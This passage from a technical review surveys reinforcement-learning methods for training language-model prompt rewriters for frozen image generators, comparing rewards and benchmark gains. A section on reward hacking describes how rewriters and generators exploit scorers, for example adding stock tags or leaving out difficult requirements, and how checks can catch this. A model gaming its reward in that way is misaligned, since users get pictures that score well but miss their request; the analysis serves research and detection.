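At the start of each round, the current rewriter also becomes the new reference model. This lets the rewriter keep changing, but it weakens the KL penalty. If rewards stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, four rounds at β = 0.2 produce the same rewriter as one round at β = 0.05. Repeated DPO therefore doesn't protect a rewriter from collapse, and developers also have to choose the number of rounds carefully.

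Chen and colleagues also trained a version whose judge votes on aesthetics as well. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real requests, GPT-4o rated the images from its rewritten prompts more attractive than those from the user prompts 81.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that a language model with suitable instructions but no DPO training often improves the images too by expanding the prompts, so only part of the gain comes from DPO.

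### One model as rewriter and judge

POET's judge stays fixed throughout training, so training can't correct its mistakes. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the judge along with the rewriter by using one model for both jobs. That model was VILA-1.5, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and a frozen Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated the images.

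The model first learns by imitation, from about 104,000 pairs of plain and expanded prompts and 52,000 examples of judging. A larger VILA model wrote the judgments. Then the loop begins:

1. The model writes eight candidates for a user prompt, and the generator makes an image from each.
2. The same model rates each image from 0 to 5 for beauty, for likely human preference and for agreement with the user prompt. It does this three times, and the program averages the results.
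3. The candidates with the highest and lowest totals form a pair for DPO.
4. The model also grades its own written judgments, and the better and worse ones form further pairs, which train it as a judge.

Yang and colleagues ran two rounds, with 10,000 and then 20,000 user prompts. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.95 after imitation to 6.31 after the first round and 6.59 after the second. The first-round score was lower with fewer candidates per prompt, at 6.16 with four and 6.03 with two, probably because a smaller group has a smaller gap between its best and worst candidates.

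The final score was 6.59 with self-judging and 6.26 with a judge that did not learn. The self-judging model picked the image that people preferred in 48.0% of Pick-a-Pic comparisons before any training, 66.1% after imitation and 66.4% after the first round of DPO. The last gain, 0.3 points, is too small to explain much of the difference in final scores, so most of it must come from something else, perhaps the effect of the extra judging data on the shared weights.

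People saw less improvement than the aesthetic score suggests. Twenty volunteers preferred the final rewriter's images to those of the imitation-only version about 55% of the time. The rewriter also still used stock phrases. The most common words in its rewrites were "fantasy" and "intricate", sometimes repeated within a sentence. Replacing Promptist's scorers with a judge did not stop this, and the imitation data may be one reason.

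### Reasoning before the rewrite

Stock phrases can make a picture prettier, but they don't help with a request such as "a photo of a couch below a vase". Image generators tend to get such layouts wrong because vases rarely appear above couches, so a useful rewrite has to invent a plausible reason for the arrangement.

In *RePrompt*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the rewriter to work this out in writing first. Given the couch and the vase, it reasons that the vase could stand on a shelf above the couch. It then describes a living room with a floating wooden shelf, and the generator receives only that description.

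The rewriter is Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the frozen generator is FLUX.1-dev. After supervised fine-tuning on 8,000 prompts, the rewriter trains with GRPO on another 1,000. For each prompt it produces four rollouts, each with its own reasoning, rewrite and image. The reward combines ImageReward with a score from GPT-4V. It also adds one point if the output follows the required format and subtracts one if it doesn't, and does the same for keeping the rewrite between 15 and 77 tokens. GRPO turns the four rewards into advantages, which raise or lower the probability of the reasoning and the rewrite together. Reasoning that leads to good images therefore becomes more likely, even though the reasoning itself isn't graded.

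Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on GenEval:

| Rewriter for FLUX.1-dev | GenEval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.68 |
| Imitation only | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 0.72 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 0.76 |

Without the reasoning, reinforcement learning did not improve on the untrained model. But raising the reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 2,048 lowered the full method's score from 0.76 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning adds invented details or dilutes the request.

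They also offer a mathematical explanation, which is weaker than the experiment. The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within one line of reasoning + variance between lines of reasoning.

Because the first part can't exceed the total, Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the reward less noisy and training more efficient. But GRPO samples a new line of reasoning for every rollout, so both parts are present during training. If one of two equally likely lines of reasoning always earns 0.2 and the other always earns 0.8, the variance within each is zero, but rewards still vary across rollouts, and GRPO learns from that variation. The proof also compares two quantities within the same reasoning model, so it can't show that a model without reasoning would have noisier rewards.

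The table shows that imitation added four points to RePrompt's final score, but Chen and colleagues left it out of POET because their early experiments suggested that it made the rewriter explore less and fit the training prompts too closely. Model size may explain the difference, since RePrompt's 3-billion-parameter rewriter had more to learn than POET's 70-billion-parameter one, which could already write detailed prompts. Wu and colleagues built RePrompt's training prompts from GenEval's own six templates, with other objects, but this seems to have raised the score only slightly. When they retrained the rewriter on requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from 100,000 varied photographs, it still scored 0.75.

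### Several rewards at once

Developers usually want images that are attractive, faithful and free of errors, and they often have a separate scorer for each. GRPO needs one number, so the simplest solution is to add the scores up. The scorer with the widest spread then dominates. Suppose four rewrites receive these scores:

| Rewrite | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Sum | GRPO advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
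| 1 | 22.0 | 0.34 | 22.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 0.32 | 22.82 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 0.30 | 23.30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 0.28 | 23.78 | 1.34 |

HPSv2.1 ranks the rewrites in the opposite order to PickScore, but its scores are too close together to affect the advantages.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *APE*, a project at NVIDIA, use a variant called group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). For each reward k, it computes a separate advantage within the group, then adds the advantages with chosen weights:

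combined advantage = Σ wₖ · (rewardₖ − group meanₖ) / group standard deviationₖ.

A final step rescales the result across the whole batch. In the example, with equal weights, the two rewards cancel and all four rewrites get an advantage of zero, which is reasonable because the scores conflict completely. RePrompt also rescales its rewards before adding them, but GDPO does so separately for each group. This can exaggerate trivial differences. If four images are almost equally faithful, the tiny gaps between them count as much as large gaps in beauty.

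Huang and colleagues tested whether very small language models could rewrite prompts. Without training for the task, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, lowered the average HPSv2.1 score of the generator Z-Image-turbo from 0.300 to 0.280. After GRPO with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, the same model raised the score to 0.323. Because the test used the training reward, this result shows that the training worked but not that people would like the images more. In another run, they trained on a combination of PickScore, CLIP score and HPSv2.1. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 1.06 without a rewriter to 1.19 with the trained one.

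For complicated requests, they split the work among several agents, each of them a language model with its own task. A router decides which aspects of the prompt need more detail, choosing from ten fields such as lighting and composition. A separate rewriter expands each chosen field, and a composer joins the results into one prompt. The agents first imitate 10,000 examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, and then train for 30 steps with GDPO, using groups of eight. Huang and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time, with Qwen3-4B as the language model and Z-Image-turbo as the generator, and measured the results on UniGenBench, a test of how well images follow their prompts:

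| Rewriter | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 81.7% |
| One untrained model | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Several untrained agents | 77.2% | 82.9% |
| Agents after imitation | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Agents after imitation and GDPO | 83.6% | 85.1% |

On short prompts, splitting the task and imitating Gemini each added about five points, while reinforcement learning added just over one. On long prompts, reinforcement learning added almost nothing. It ran for only thirty steps, and all the agents share one final reward, so a router that makes a good choice gets no credit if the composer spoils the result. Huang and colleagues name this shared reward as the main limitation. The table reports the reinforcement learning stage only as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the small gain comes from normalising each reward separately.

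### Changing the prompt while the image forms

Each of these rewriters produces a single prompt, which the generator uses at every denoising step. The early steps determine an image's layout and the later steps its fine detail, so different wording might help at different steps.

PAE, the 2024 rewriter from *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation*, already had some control over this because it set the strength and timing of each modifier it added. It could, for example, hold back "intricate" until the layout was complete. However, it fixed the whole schedule before image generation began.

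In *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Lee and Ye (2025) show the rewriter the unfinished image. They later presented the method as *PromptLoop* at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. The rewriter is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, and the generators include Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL.

An unfinished image is mostly noise, but the program can estimate what it will become. In a flow-matching generator, subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture leaves only the image:

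(1 − t) · image + t · noise − t · (noise − image) = image.

The network only predicts the velocity, so the result is a blurry guess, especially early on. Diffusion models allow a similar calculation from the predicted noise. PromptLoop uses the guess as follows:

1. The generator starts from pure noise with the user prompt.
2. At a chosen step, the program estimates the finished image and shows it to the rewriter, along with the user prompt, the latest rewrite, the current step and the name of the reward.
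3. The rewriter writes a new prompt, and the generator continues with it until the next chosen step.
4. When the image is complete, a scorer compares it with the user prompt, and GRPO uses that single reward to train all the revisions that led to it.

The model revises the prompt twice per image during training, at random steps, and five times in normal use. Lee and Ye use a very small KL coefficient of 0.005 when training on a single reward. When they combine several rewards, they drop the KL penalty and instead instruct the model to change the user's prompt as little as possible.

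The trained rewriter tends to revise prompts in a pattern that nobody programmed. Its first revisions mostly set the general look, with phrases such as "vivid colors". The middle revisions add concrete objects and textures, such as a multicolored bucket hat and choppy waves for a corgi on a beach. The last revisions either keep such details or return to general phrases about the atmosphere.

The extra control requires more access to the generator. Lee and Ye don't change the generator's weights, but their program must be able to stop it partway, read the unfinished image and swap the prompt. PAE needs control over the strength and timing of words. A commercial service that only accepts a prompt and returns a finished picture allows neither, though it is enough for the rewriters that produce a single plain prompt, from Promptist to APE.

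## What the rewriter is rewarded for

PPO, GFlowNets, DPO and GRPO all train the rewriter to raise its reward, but none of them can correct a bad reward. The second premise of the case for rewriting is that users like the pictures better when training raises the reward. Earlier rewriters gave mixed evidence for this. Promptist's aesthetic gains came with a loss of requested details, and volunteers only slightly preferred images from Yang and colleagues' self-rewarding model to those from its imitation-only version.

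Two newer projects put more effort into the reward. Tencent trained a model to check images for specific kinds of mistakes, and Alibaba's Qwen team had a model compare images side by side.

### A reward built from 24 kinds of mistake

Tencent described its rewriter in *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at CVPR that June. The project starts from a list of 24 things that image generators get wrong, such as negation ("A bowl of beef noodles, no scallions"), counting, facial expressions and the position of text on a poster. A reward model called AlignEvaluator learned from images scored on each item in the list. Given a new image and a prompt, it returns a single number.

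Before the rewriter meets this reward, it learns by imitation. Its training examples come from a four-step process:

1. A captioning model writes short descriptions of images from a pool of 3.26 million. This produces 2.26 million stand-ins for user prompts.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a line of reasoning and several candidate rewrites for a prompt.
3. Gemini also discards examples that lose information or change the meaning, which reduces a million examples to 611,921.
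4. Tencent's generator makes images from the remaining candidates, and professional annotators choose the rewrite whose image best fits the request and looks best.

The result is 485,119 triplets, each containing a user prompt, reasoning and a rewrite. The fourth step brings human judgements of images into the imitation stage, so even a rewriter trained only by imitation has learned something about what people prefer.

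The rewriter, a language model with 7 billion parameters, then trains with GRPO on about 50,000 other prompts, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. It writes eight rewrites of each prompt, and a frozen HunyuanImage 2.1 generates an image from each rewrite, so one pass through the prompts produces about 400,000 images.

In the 2025 paper, AlignEvaluator compares each image with the user prompt. Papernotes' *PromptEnhancer*, a third-party summary of the conference version, gives a formula that compares the image with the rewrite. Comparing with the user prompt, as Promptist did, stops the rewriter from earning a higher reward by dropping a requirement such as "no scallions". But AlignEvaluator was trained on images paired with long rewrites, so using the user prompt means scoring images against shorter text than it was trained on.

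Wang and colleagues tested the rewriter on 6,687 prompts labelled with the kinds of requirement they contain. Accuracy rose for 20 of the 24 kinds, and by 5.1 percentage points on average. These are the largest gains and the weakest results:

| Requirement | Example | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | A lake shaped like a guitar | +17.3 |
| Impossible scene | A girl hanging from a giant dandelion above the clouds | +17.2 |
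| Counting | Four dogs | +15.0 |
| Pronoun | A ball breaks a table because "it" was made of metal | +13.9 |
| Expression | A man with a contemptuous look | +12.0 |
| Features of different people | A man in a blue shirt, a woman in a yellow one | +11.3 |
| Artistic style | Horses in Chinese ink wash | +0.9 |
| Physical contact | A boxer hitting a punching bag | 0.0 |
| Size | Two large spheres | 0.0 |
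| Position of text | A title at the bottom of a poster | −0.7 |
| Interaction without contact | Einstein looking at Hawking | −0.9 |

Many of the large gains are in problems that a language model can solve before the generator starts. The language model can work out that "it" means the ball and write "a large metal ball", or describe the outline of a guitar-shaped lake. Rewording helps less when the image must show a punch hitting its target, because the request is already clear and the difficulty is in drawing it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewriting sometimes makes simple requests ambiguous or too specific, which might explain the two declines, although both are small enough to be due to chance.

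The test uses the same list of 24 mistakes as the reward, so it favours a rewriter trained on that reward. Gains on outside tests look smaller. According to Papernotes, the rewriter raised HunyuanImage 2.1's GenEval score from 0.80 to 0.82, a difference too small to mean much. On T2I-CompBench, which tests how generators combine objects and attributes, the generator's score for numbers rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

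The same summary compares PromptEnhancer with BeautifulPrompt, a 2023 rewriter trained for visual appeal. With the generator Qwen-Image, BeautifulPrompt lowered the T2I-CompBench score for spatial relations from 0.32 to 0.19, while PromptEnhancer raised it to 0.45. BeautifulPrompt's reward may not be the only cause of the drop, since the system is also older, but Promptist's similar loss of detail suggests that the reward is an important cause.

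AlignEvaluator also doesn't check what the rewriter adds, since all 24 items concern things the user asked for. The instructions for Gemini, printed in the supplement to *PromptEnhancer* (2026), include a rule to assume a photographic style if the user names none and, two rules later, a rule not to assume that the sentence describes a photo. A user who typed "a girl holding a lantern" and hoped for a painting could receive a photograph that would pass every check.

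### Imitating captions of well-designed images

Most rewriters learn to imitate a stronger language model, which has to predict what text will lead to a good picture. For Qwen-Image-PE, Zhang and colleagues started from good pictures instead. They gave a strong image generator real and synthetic requests and kept the pictures that were well designed and matched the request. They took other pictures from a filtered image collection and turned their short captions into rougher, less specific text like what a user might type.

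A vision-language model then wrote a dense caption of each picture, covering its content, lighting, composition, layout and detail. This caption became the rewrite to imitate. A language model also wrote a rationale connecting the request to the caption. The rewriter learned to produce the rationale first, then the caption and the picture's ratio of width to height.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained another copy of the rewriter on prompts that the same vision-language model had expanded directly from the requests. On Qwen-Image-Bench, a test whose criteria were developed with professional artists, the copy trained on captions scored 61.52 and the copy trained on expanded requests scored 59.86.

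The captions may have helped because they record the choices behind a good picture, and because they resemble the text that the generator learned from. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing word frequencies in prompts with those in the generator's training captions. The finished rewriter's prompts had a distance of 0.105, against 0.229 for those of Qwen-3.8-Max, a general language model without this training (zero means identical frequencies). The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so some of the improvement credited to visual design could come from resembling the generator's training captions.

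### Judging all the images together

After imitation, Zhang and colleagues trained the rewriter with GRPO. For each request, the rewriter samples G rewrites, and the frozen generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, makes one image from each. All the images in a group start from the same random seed, so a rewrite is less likely to score higher than the others because of lucky noise.

The program arranges the G images in a grid, and a vision-language model scores all of them at once on one aspect of design, such as lighting. It repeats this K times with the images in a different order and averages the scores, so that a place in the corner of the grid doesn't help or hurt. The reward for image i is

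Rᵢ = Σ λ_d · (design scoreᵢ on aspect d) + λ_a · (alignment scoreᵢ),

where the sum runs over D = 4 aspects (lighting, composition, layout and detail), the alignment score measures how well the image fits the user's request, and the λs are weights.

The weights determine how much alignment the rewriter may give up for better design. Suppose one image scores 0.8 on all four aspects of design and 0.5 on alignment, and another scores 0.6 on each aspect of design and 0.9 on alignment. If all five weights are 0.2, the first image gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If alignment has a weight of 0.4 and each aspect of design 0.15, the second does, 0.72 to 0.68.

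Judging the images in a group also saves calls to the judge. With invented but plausible numbers, G = 8 images and K = 2 orderings, the three possible methods compare as follows:

| Method | Number of calls | With D = 4, G = 8, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All images together | DK | 8 |
| Each image alone | DG | 32 |
| Every pair of images | D · G(G − 1)/2 | 112 |

With 16 images, the counts would be 8, 64 and 480. A call with a whole grid includes more image data than a call with one picture, so the saving in computing is proportionally smaller than the reduction in calls. Zhang and colleagues thought judging every pair would take too much computing to test at their scale.

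They did test the other two methods against human preferences. Annotators compared pairs of images from the training rollouts without knowing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring image 59.1% of the time when the judge had seen the whole group, and 50.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when it had scored each image alone.

Rollouts from one request often look alike, and people would probably disagree about many of them too, so 59.1% agreement is better than it sounds. Training also adds up many judgements. In 100 comparisons, a judge at 59.1% makes about 18 more correct judgements than wrong ones, while a judge at 50.9% makes about two more, so the first gives roughly ten times as much useful feedback on balance.

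GRPO makes the weaker judge's problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even small random differences between scores into full-sized advantages. This may be why reinforcement learning with single-image scores slightly lowered the benchmark result, from 61.52 to 61.36, while group scores raised it to 62.17.

### Benchmark scores and expert ratings

These are the main results on Qwen-Image-Bench, all with the same frozen generator:

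| Source of the prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|
| User's request, unaltered | 54.36 |
| Tencent's 7-billion-parameter rewriter | 55.96 |
| Tencent's 32-billion-parameter rewriter | 57.13 |
| GPT-5.5, instructed but not trained for the task | 60.10 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 9 billion parameters | 60.28 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion parameters, imitation only | 61.52 |
| Qwen-Image-PE, 397 billion parameters, complete | 62.17 |

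The benchmark's scorer is a separate model trained on expert annotations, so the rewriter was not trained on the benchmark's scores. However, the Qwen team built both the benchmark and the rewriter.

Tencent trained its rewriters with a specialised reward for agreement with the request, but they do badly even on the part of this benchmark that measures it. The larger one scored 57.55 there, against 62.11 for GPT-5.5. The rewriters were at a disadvantage because Tencent trained them for a different generator, but the result still suggests that a carefully built reward doesn't make up for a much weaker language model.

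Expert annotators also compared images for 500 requests, judging how well they fulfilled the request and how attractive they were. The largest Qwen-Image-PE model had a net win rate of 35.48% over unaltered requests. Net win rate is the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 50% wins, 35% ties and 15% losses would give 35%. The model's net win rate was 32.30% over Tencent's larger rewriter, 17.09% over GPT-5.5 and 13.60% over the rewriter supplied with FLUX 3 Image Klein, a recent generator.

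With 500 requests, margins of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are better evidence than the judgments of Promptist's three annotators that a modern rewriter produces pictures people prefer. But the experts rated only the complete system, so their preferences can't show whether the reward contributed to the improvement.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

The complete Qwen-Image-PE scored 7.81 points higher than unaltered requests. Imitation accounted for 7.16 of those points and reinforcement learning for the other 0.65, or about 8%. GPT-5.5 gained 5.74 points, almost three-quarters as much, without any training for the task.

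Reinforcement learning looks more important when the comparison starts from GPT-5.5, which any developer can use. Qwen-Image-PE scored 2.07 points higher than GPT-5.5, and the 0.65 points gained from reinforcement learning are nearly a third of that. That gain is an average, and the effect was uneven across the benchmark. During reinforcement learning, the lighting score rose from 72.14 to 77.64, while layout hardly improved. Real-world fidelity, one of the benchmark's five main parts, fell from 55.82 to 55.57.

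Other systems give very different figures. The table shows how much of each total gain came after the imitation stage:

| System and test | No rewriter | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Share from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-PE, Qwen-Image-Bench | 54.36 | 61.52 | 62.17 | 8% |
| APE, short prompts | 69.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 9% |
| PromptEnhancer, its own test | 81.0 | 85.29 | 88.15 | 40% |
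| Promptist, COCO | −0.38 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 42% |
| RePrompt, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 70% |

The PromptEnhancer figures come from Papernotes' summary. They add up to a gain of 7.15 points, not the 5.1 in the 2025 paper, so the two versions probably average their results differently. The summary also lists a variant that imitated rewrites without any reasoning and scored 86.0. The final system scored 2.15 points higher than this variant, which is 30% of the total gain.

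The quality of the imitation stage and the test's similarity to the reward seem to explain much of the spread. Qwen-Image-PE started from a very large language model and excellent examples, and Huang and colleagues trained their small APE agents to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro, so in both cases imitation had already produced most of the available gain. RePrompt, by contrast, had 3 billion parameters and only 8,000 examples. Promptist was tested on its training reward, and PromptEnhancer's test used the same list of mistakes as its reward. RePrompt is a partial exception because its rewards, ImageReward and GPT-4V, are quite different from GenEval's object detector.

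A developer with access to a strong language model can get most of the improvement from rewriting without any reward, so the reward matters less than the attention to reinforcement learning would suggest. This makes the second premise less important, but doesn't show that it is true.

### Choosing captions by their images

*Prune to Expand* (Wu, Sun and Ma, 2026) found almost no benefit from training the rewriter to imitate the captions that help the generator most, which is the obvious thing to try if imitation accounts for most of the rewriter's gains.

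They had a vision-language model write a dense caption for each image in a large collection, then a short prompt like one a user might type. A frozen Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo made one image from the caption and one from the short prompt. The caption's gain was the difference between their scores on HPS v2, a preference model, with both images scored against the short prompt. Wu and colleagues then trained one rewriter on the 10,000 pairs with the largest gains and an identical one on the 10,000 with the smallest:

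| Training pairs | Short prompt | Dense caption | Gain | Rewriter trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gains | 26.15 | 29.35 | 3.20 | 27.27 |
| Smallest gains | 29.58 | 29.71 | 0.13 | 27.13 |

The last column shows the HPS v2 score on 200 new prompts. Images scored 26.21 without a rewriter and 26.73 with an untrained one. Training on pairs with about 25 times the gain raised the trained rewriter's score by only 0.14 points.

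The result is less surprising than that ratio suggests, because the captions in the two sets are about equally good. Those in the small-gain set score slightly higher. The sets differ in their short prompts, and a large gain mostly means that the generator handled the short prompt badly. Imitation training doesn't use that information, since the rewriter learns to reproduce the caption however poor the picture from the short prompt was. The experiment shows that gain is a bad way to select training examples, but it doesn't compare good captions with bad ones.

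Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, which applies to both sets. A dense caption describes one particular image, including details that nobody could predict from the request, such as three pendant lights when the person typed only "a bathtub". A rewriter that has to reproduce such details can only memorise them or guess.

The researchers tested this by deleting sentences from the captions. When a language model removed whatever it considered irrelevant, the trained rewriter's score fell from 27.27 to 26.46, which is lower than its score without training. When they accepted a deletion only if it lowered the score of the caption's image by no more than 0.1 points, the rewriter's score rose to 27.59. Their final method doesn't require generating images. A language model prepares three progressively shorter versions of each caption, and the program uses the shortest one that removes no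 more than 40% of the text.

In a larger test with four kinds of picture, the average HPS v2 score was 26.85 without a rewriter, 26.98 with an untrained rewriter, 27.10 with one trained to imitate full captions and 27.26 with one trained to imitate shortened captions. These improvements are small, and imitation sometimes lowered the score. On design prompts for the BAGEL generator, the rewriter trained on full captions scored 27.12, compared with 27.34 for the untrained one.

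On GenEval, the rewriter trained on shortened captions raised the score much more, from 43.3% to 74.2%. The two tests used different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a rewriter can correct many missing or miscounted objects while barely changing a preference score. A developer who used HPS v2 as the only reward might reward the rewriter very little for the change that users would notice most.

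### Exploiting a scorer through wording

A scorer that undervalues some improvements can also overvalue some superficial changes. A fine-tuned generator can exploit this by changing how it generates images. A rewriter can exploit it only by changing the prompt, but adding a single tag can be enough, as with Promptist's "artstation".

Most research on reward hacking in image generation concerns fine-tuned generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time. With HPS as the reward, the pictures became unrealistically colourful and matched their prompts less well. With an object detector as the reward, they became plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Every reward also led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs and misshapen tennis rackets. Combining HPS with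 the detector only partly helped.

Other teams have found similar problems in fine-tuned generators. *GARDO* (2025), which proposes a remedy, reports that standard methods such as Flow-GRPO reduce image quality when the reward is for readable text. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 for 500 steps earned high scores with attractive, people-centred pictures that broke specific requirements in the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage unrequested, garbled text, and that images drift towards photorealism even when the prompt specifies a cartoon.

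These experiments don't show that rewriters behave in the same way. But several of the exploits have an obvious equivalent in wording. The last column here is a guess at what a rewriter could write, not a list of phrases observed in these studies:

| Exploit in a fine-tuned generator | Reward | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive colour | HPS | "vivid, saturated colours" |
| Plain scenes with central objects | Object detector | "centred on a plain background" |
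| Photorealism instead of a cartoon | Preference and rubric rewards | "realistic photograph" |
| Attractive picture that breaks requirements | HPSv3 | Leave out the difficult requirement |

The rewriter trained in PromptLoop tends to add "vivid colors" in its first revisions. The phrase alone isn't enough to tell whether this is a sensible improvement or the rewriter is starting to exploit its reward.

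It is harder to distort objects on purpose by rewriting the prompt than by fine-tuning the generator. The rewriter can't damage whatever ability a frozen generator has to draw a tennis racket. Hong and colleagues found that several quality measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps of HPS training. A rewriter's training can fail too, but the worst result is bad prompts for a generator that still works.

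The rewriter may still fail to avoid distortions, because the scorers often don't penalize them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with visible distortions and one without, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. This test involves no training, so it applies to both rewriters and fine-tuned generators. ImageReward matched the human labels 68% of the time and HPS 53%. The aesthetic score matched them only 42% of the time, so it rated the distorted image higher more often than the clean one. If one rewrite leads to a crowded scene with malformed hands and another to a simpler scene without them, these rewards may push the rewriter toward the crowded scene.

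The KL penalty gives a rewriter limited protection because it measures changes in the probability of words, not changes in the picture. Replacing "cartoon" with "photograph" changes only one word of the prompt but alters every part of the image. With PromptEnhancer's coefficient of 0.001, making a rewrite ten times as probable adds a penalty of only 0.0023. Promptist's coefficient of 0.2 raises that penalty to 0.46, yet Promptist still learned to rely on a few stock endings.

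*GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test on a rewriter that turns a structured description of a poster or other graphic design into a prompt for a frozen generator. The reward averages measures such as readable text, correct colours, the number of elements and similarity to the original design. The rewriter has no imitation stage, so all of its improvement over the untrained language model comes from reinforcement learning.

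The average reward rose from 0.398 to 0.559 on the generator FLUX.1-dev and from 0.560 to 0.647 on the newer FLUX.2-dev. On FLUX.1-dev, the score for readable text rose from 0.446 to 0.643. The input includes the correct text, so this part of the reward is easy to check and hard to satisfy with a stock phrase.

Deganutti and colleagues also used a measure that was not part of the reward. A vision-language model described the apparent message, audience and tone of each design, and GPT-5.5 judged how well the description matched the designer's intention. For FLUX.1-dev the score barely changed, from 52.5 to 52.7. For FLUX.2-dev it fell from 65.0 to 61.6, although the reward rose by 0.087. The fall may not be real, because the test had only 100 designs and most of the simpler measures of word overlap between the descriptions rose slightly. Still, there was no clear evidence that the designs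 conveyed their message better, even though they clearly improved in the parts that the reward measured.

Developers can add checks for exploits they already know about. Hong and colleagues gave a vision-language model an instruction for spotting distortions, refined automatically on about 200 example images. The model chose the clean image 80% of the time. Adding this check to HPS when fine-tuning Janus-Pro raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

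To detect exploits that are a matter of degree, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* compares each picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt. Some prompts call for realism, so realism alone is not suspicious, but a picture much more realistic than the original generator's might be. A rewriter's developers could similarly compare each picture with one made from the user's unaltered prompt. Promptist already generated that image to calculate its aesthetic gain, but never used it to check whether a cartoon had become a photograph.

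## How much a prompt can change a frozen generator's output

Even with a perfect reward, a rewriter can only choose among pictures that the frozen generator already makes for some wording. The case for rewriting therefore first assumes that, for a typical request, another wording gives a clearly better picture. How often this is true depends on what went wrong with the original picture.

### The best prompt sets the limit

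Let r(y) be the average reward of the images that the frozen generator makes from prompt y, with every image scored against the user prompt x. A rewriter picks y with probability π(y|x). Its images are therefore a mixture of what the generator makes from each prompt, and its average reward is

Σ π(y|x) · r(y) ≤ max r(y).

However well a developer trains the rewriter, its average reward for a request can't exceed that of the best prompt, because an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

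Suppose a user asks for seven candles, and a picture succeeds if it contains exactly seven. The percentages here are invented:

| Prompt | Success, frozen generator | Success, fine-tuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| "seven candles" | 20% | 75% |
| "seven lit candles in a row" | 30% | 80% |
| "three candles on the upper shelf, four on the lower shelf" | 45% | 85% |

A rewriter that writes the shelf prompt 80% of the time and the row prompt 20% of the time succeeds in 42% of cases, while one that always writes the shelf prompt succeeds in 45%. If the shelf prompt is the best wording, no rewriter can exceed 45% with one image per request. Fine-tuning the generator can exceed it because fine-tuning changes how often each prompt succeeds.

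Generating several images from the same prompt raises the chance that at least one is correct. For the shelf prompt, four images include a correct one 91% of the time (1 − 0.55⁴), but a person or program then has to pick it out.

The limit also assumes that the rewriter knows nothing about the starting noise. Two prompts might each succeed with 45% of noise patterns, but with different ones. A rewriter that could choose between them based on the noise would then succeed up to 90% of the time. PromptLoop's rewriter may get some of this advantage, because it sees the unfinished image before revising the prompt.

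Fresh noise changes the image less in newer generators than in older ones. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) used CLIP to measure the similarity of images made from the same prompt. In its examples, similarity was 0.58 to 0.72 for the older Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.92 to 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev. Having a language model reword the prompt lowered FLUX.1-dev's figure to 0.84 or 0.85. When a prompt's images look nearly the same, they tend to be right or wrong together, so rewording the prompt is more likely to fix a wrong image than trying the same wording again.

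Because nobody can test every possible prompt, the best experimental result so far is only a lower bound on how much a prompt can change a frozen generator's output.

### Requests that leave something unsaid

A picture may be wrong because the request left out something the generator needed. For example, "a beach in Spain under a first-quarter moon" specifies the moon's shape only for a reader who knows some astronomy. A rewriter can describe it as "a half moon with its right side lit", so the picture no longer depends on how the generator interprets "first-quarter".

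In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Swift-Image, a generator with 6 billion parameters, and trained a prompt rewriter for it. On 1,000 prompts that call for expert knowledge or planning, the rewriter raised Swift-Image's average score from 2.49 to 4.63 out of 5. On the more ordinary requests in Qwen-Image-Bench, it raised the score from 51.10 to 56.33.

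Hu and colleagues conclude that complex image generation is increasingly limited by interpretation and planning, not just by drawing ability. But the same rewriter raised the score of FLUX.2-klein-4B, a smaller generator that started at nearly the same level, only from 2.42 to 3.19. FLUX.2-klein-4B may be unable to draw what the rewrites describe, or it may respond badly to prompts in a style developed for Swift-Image.

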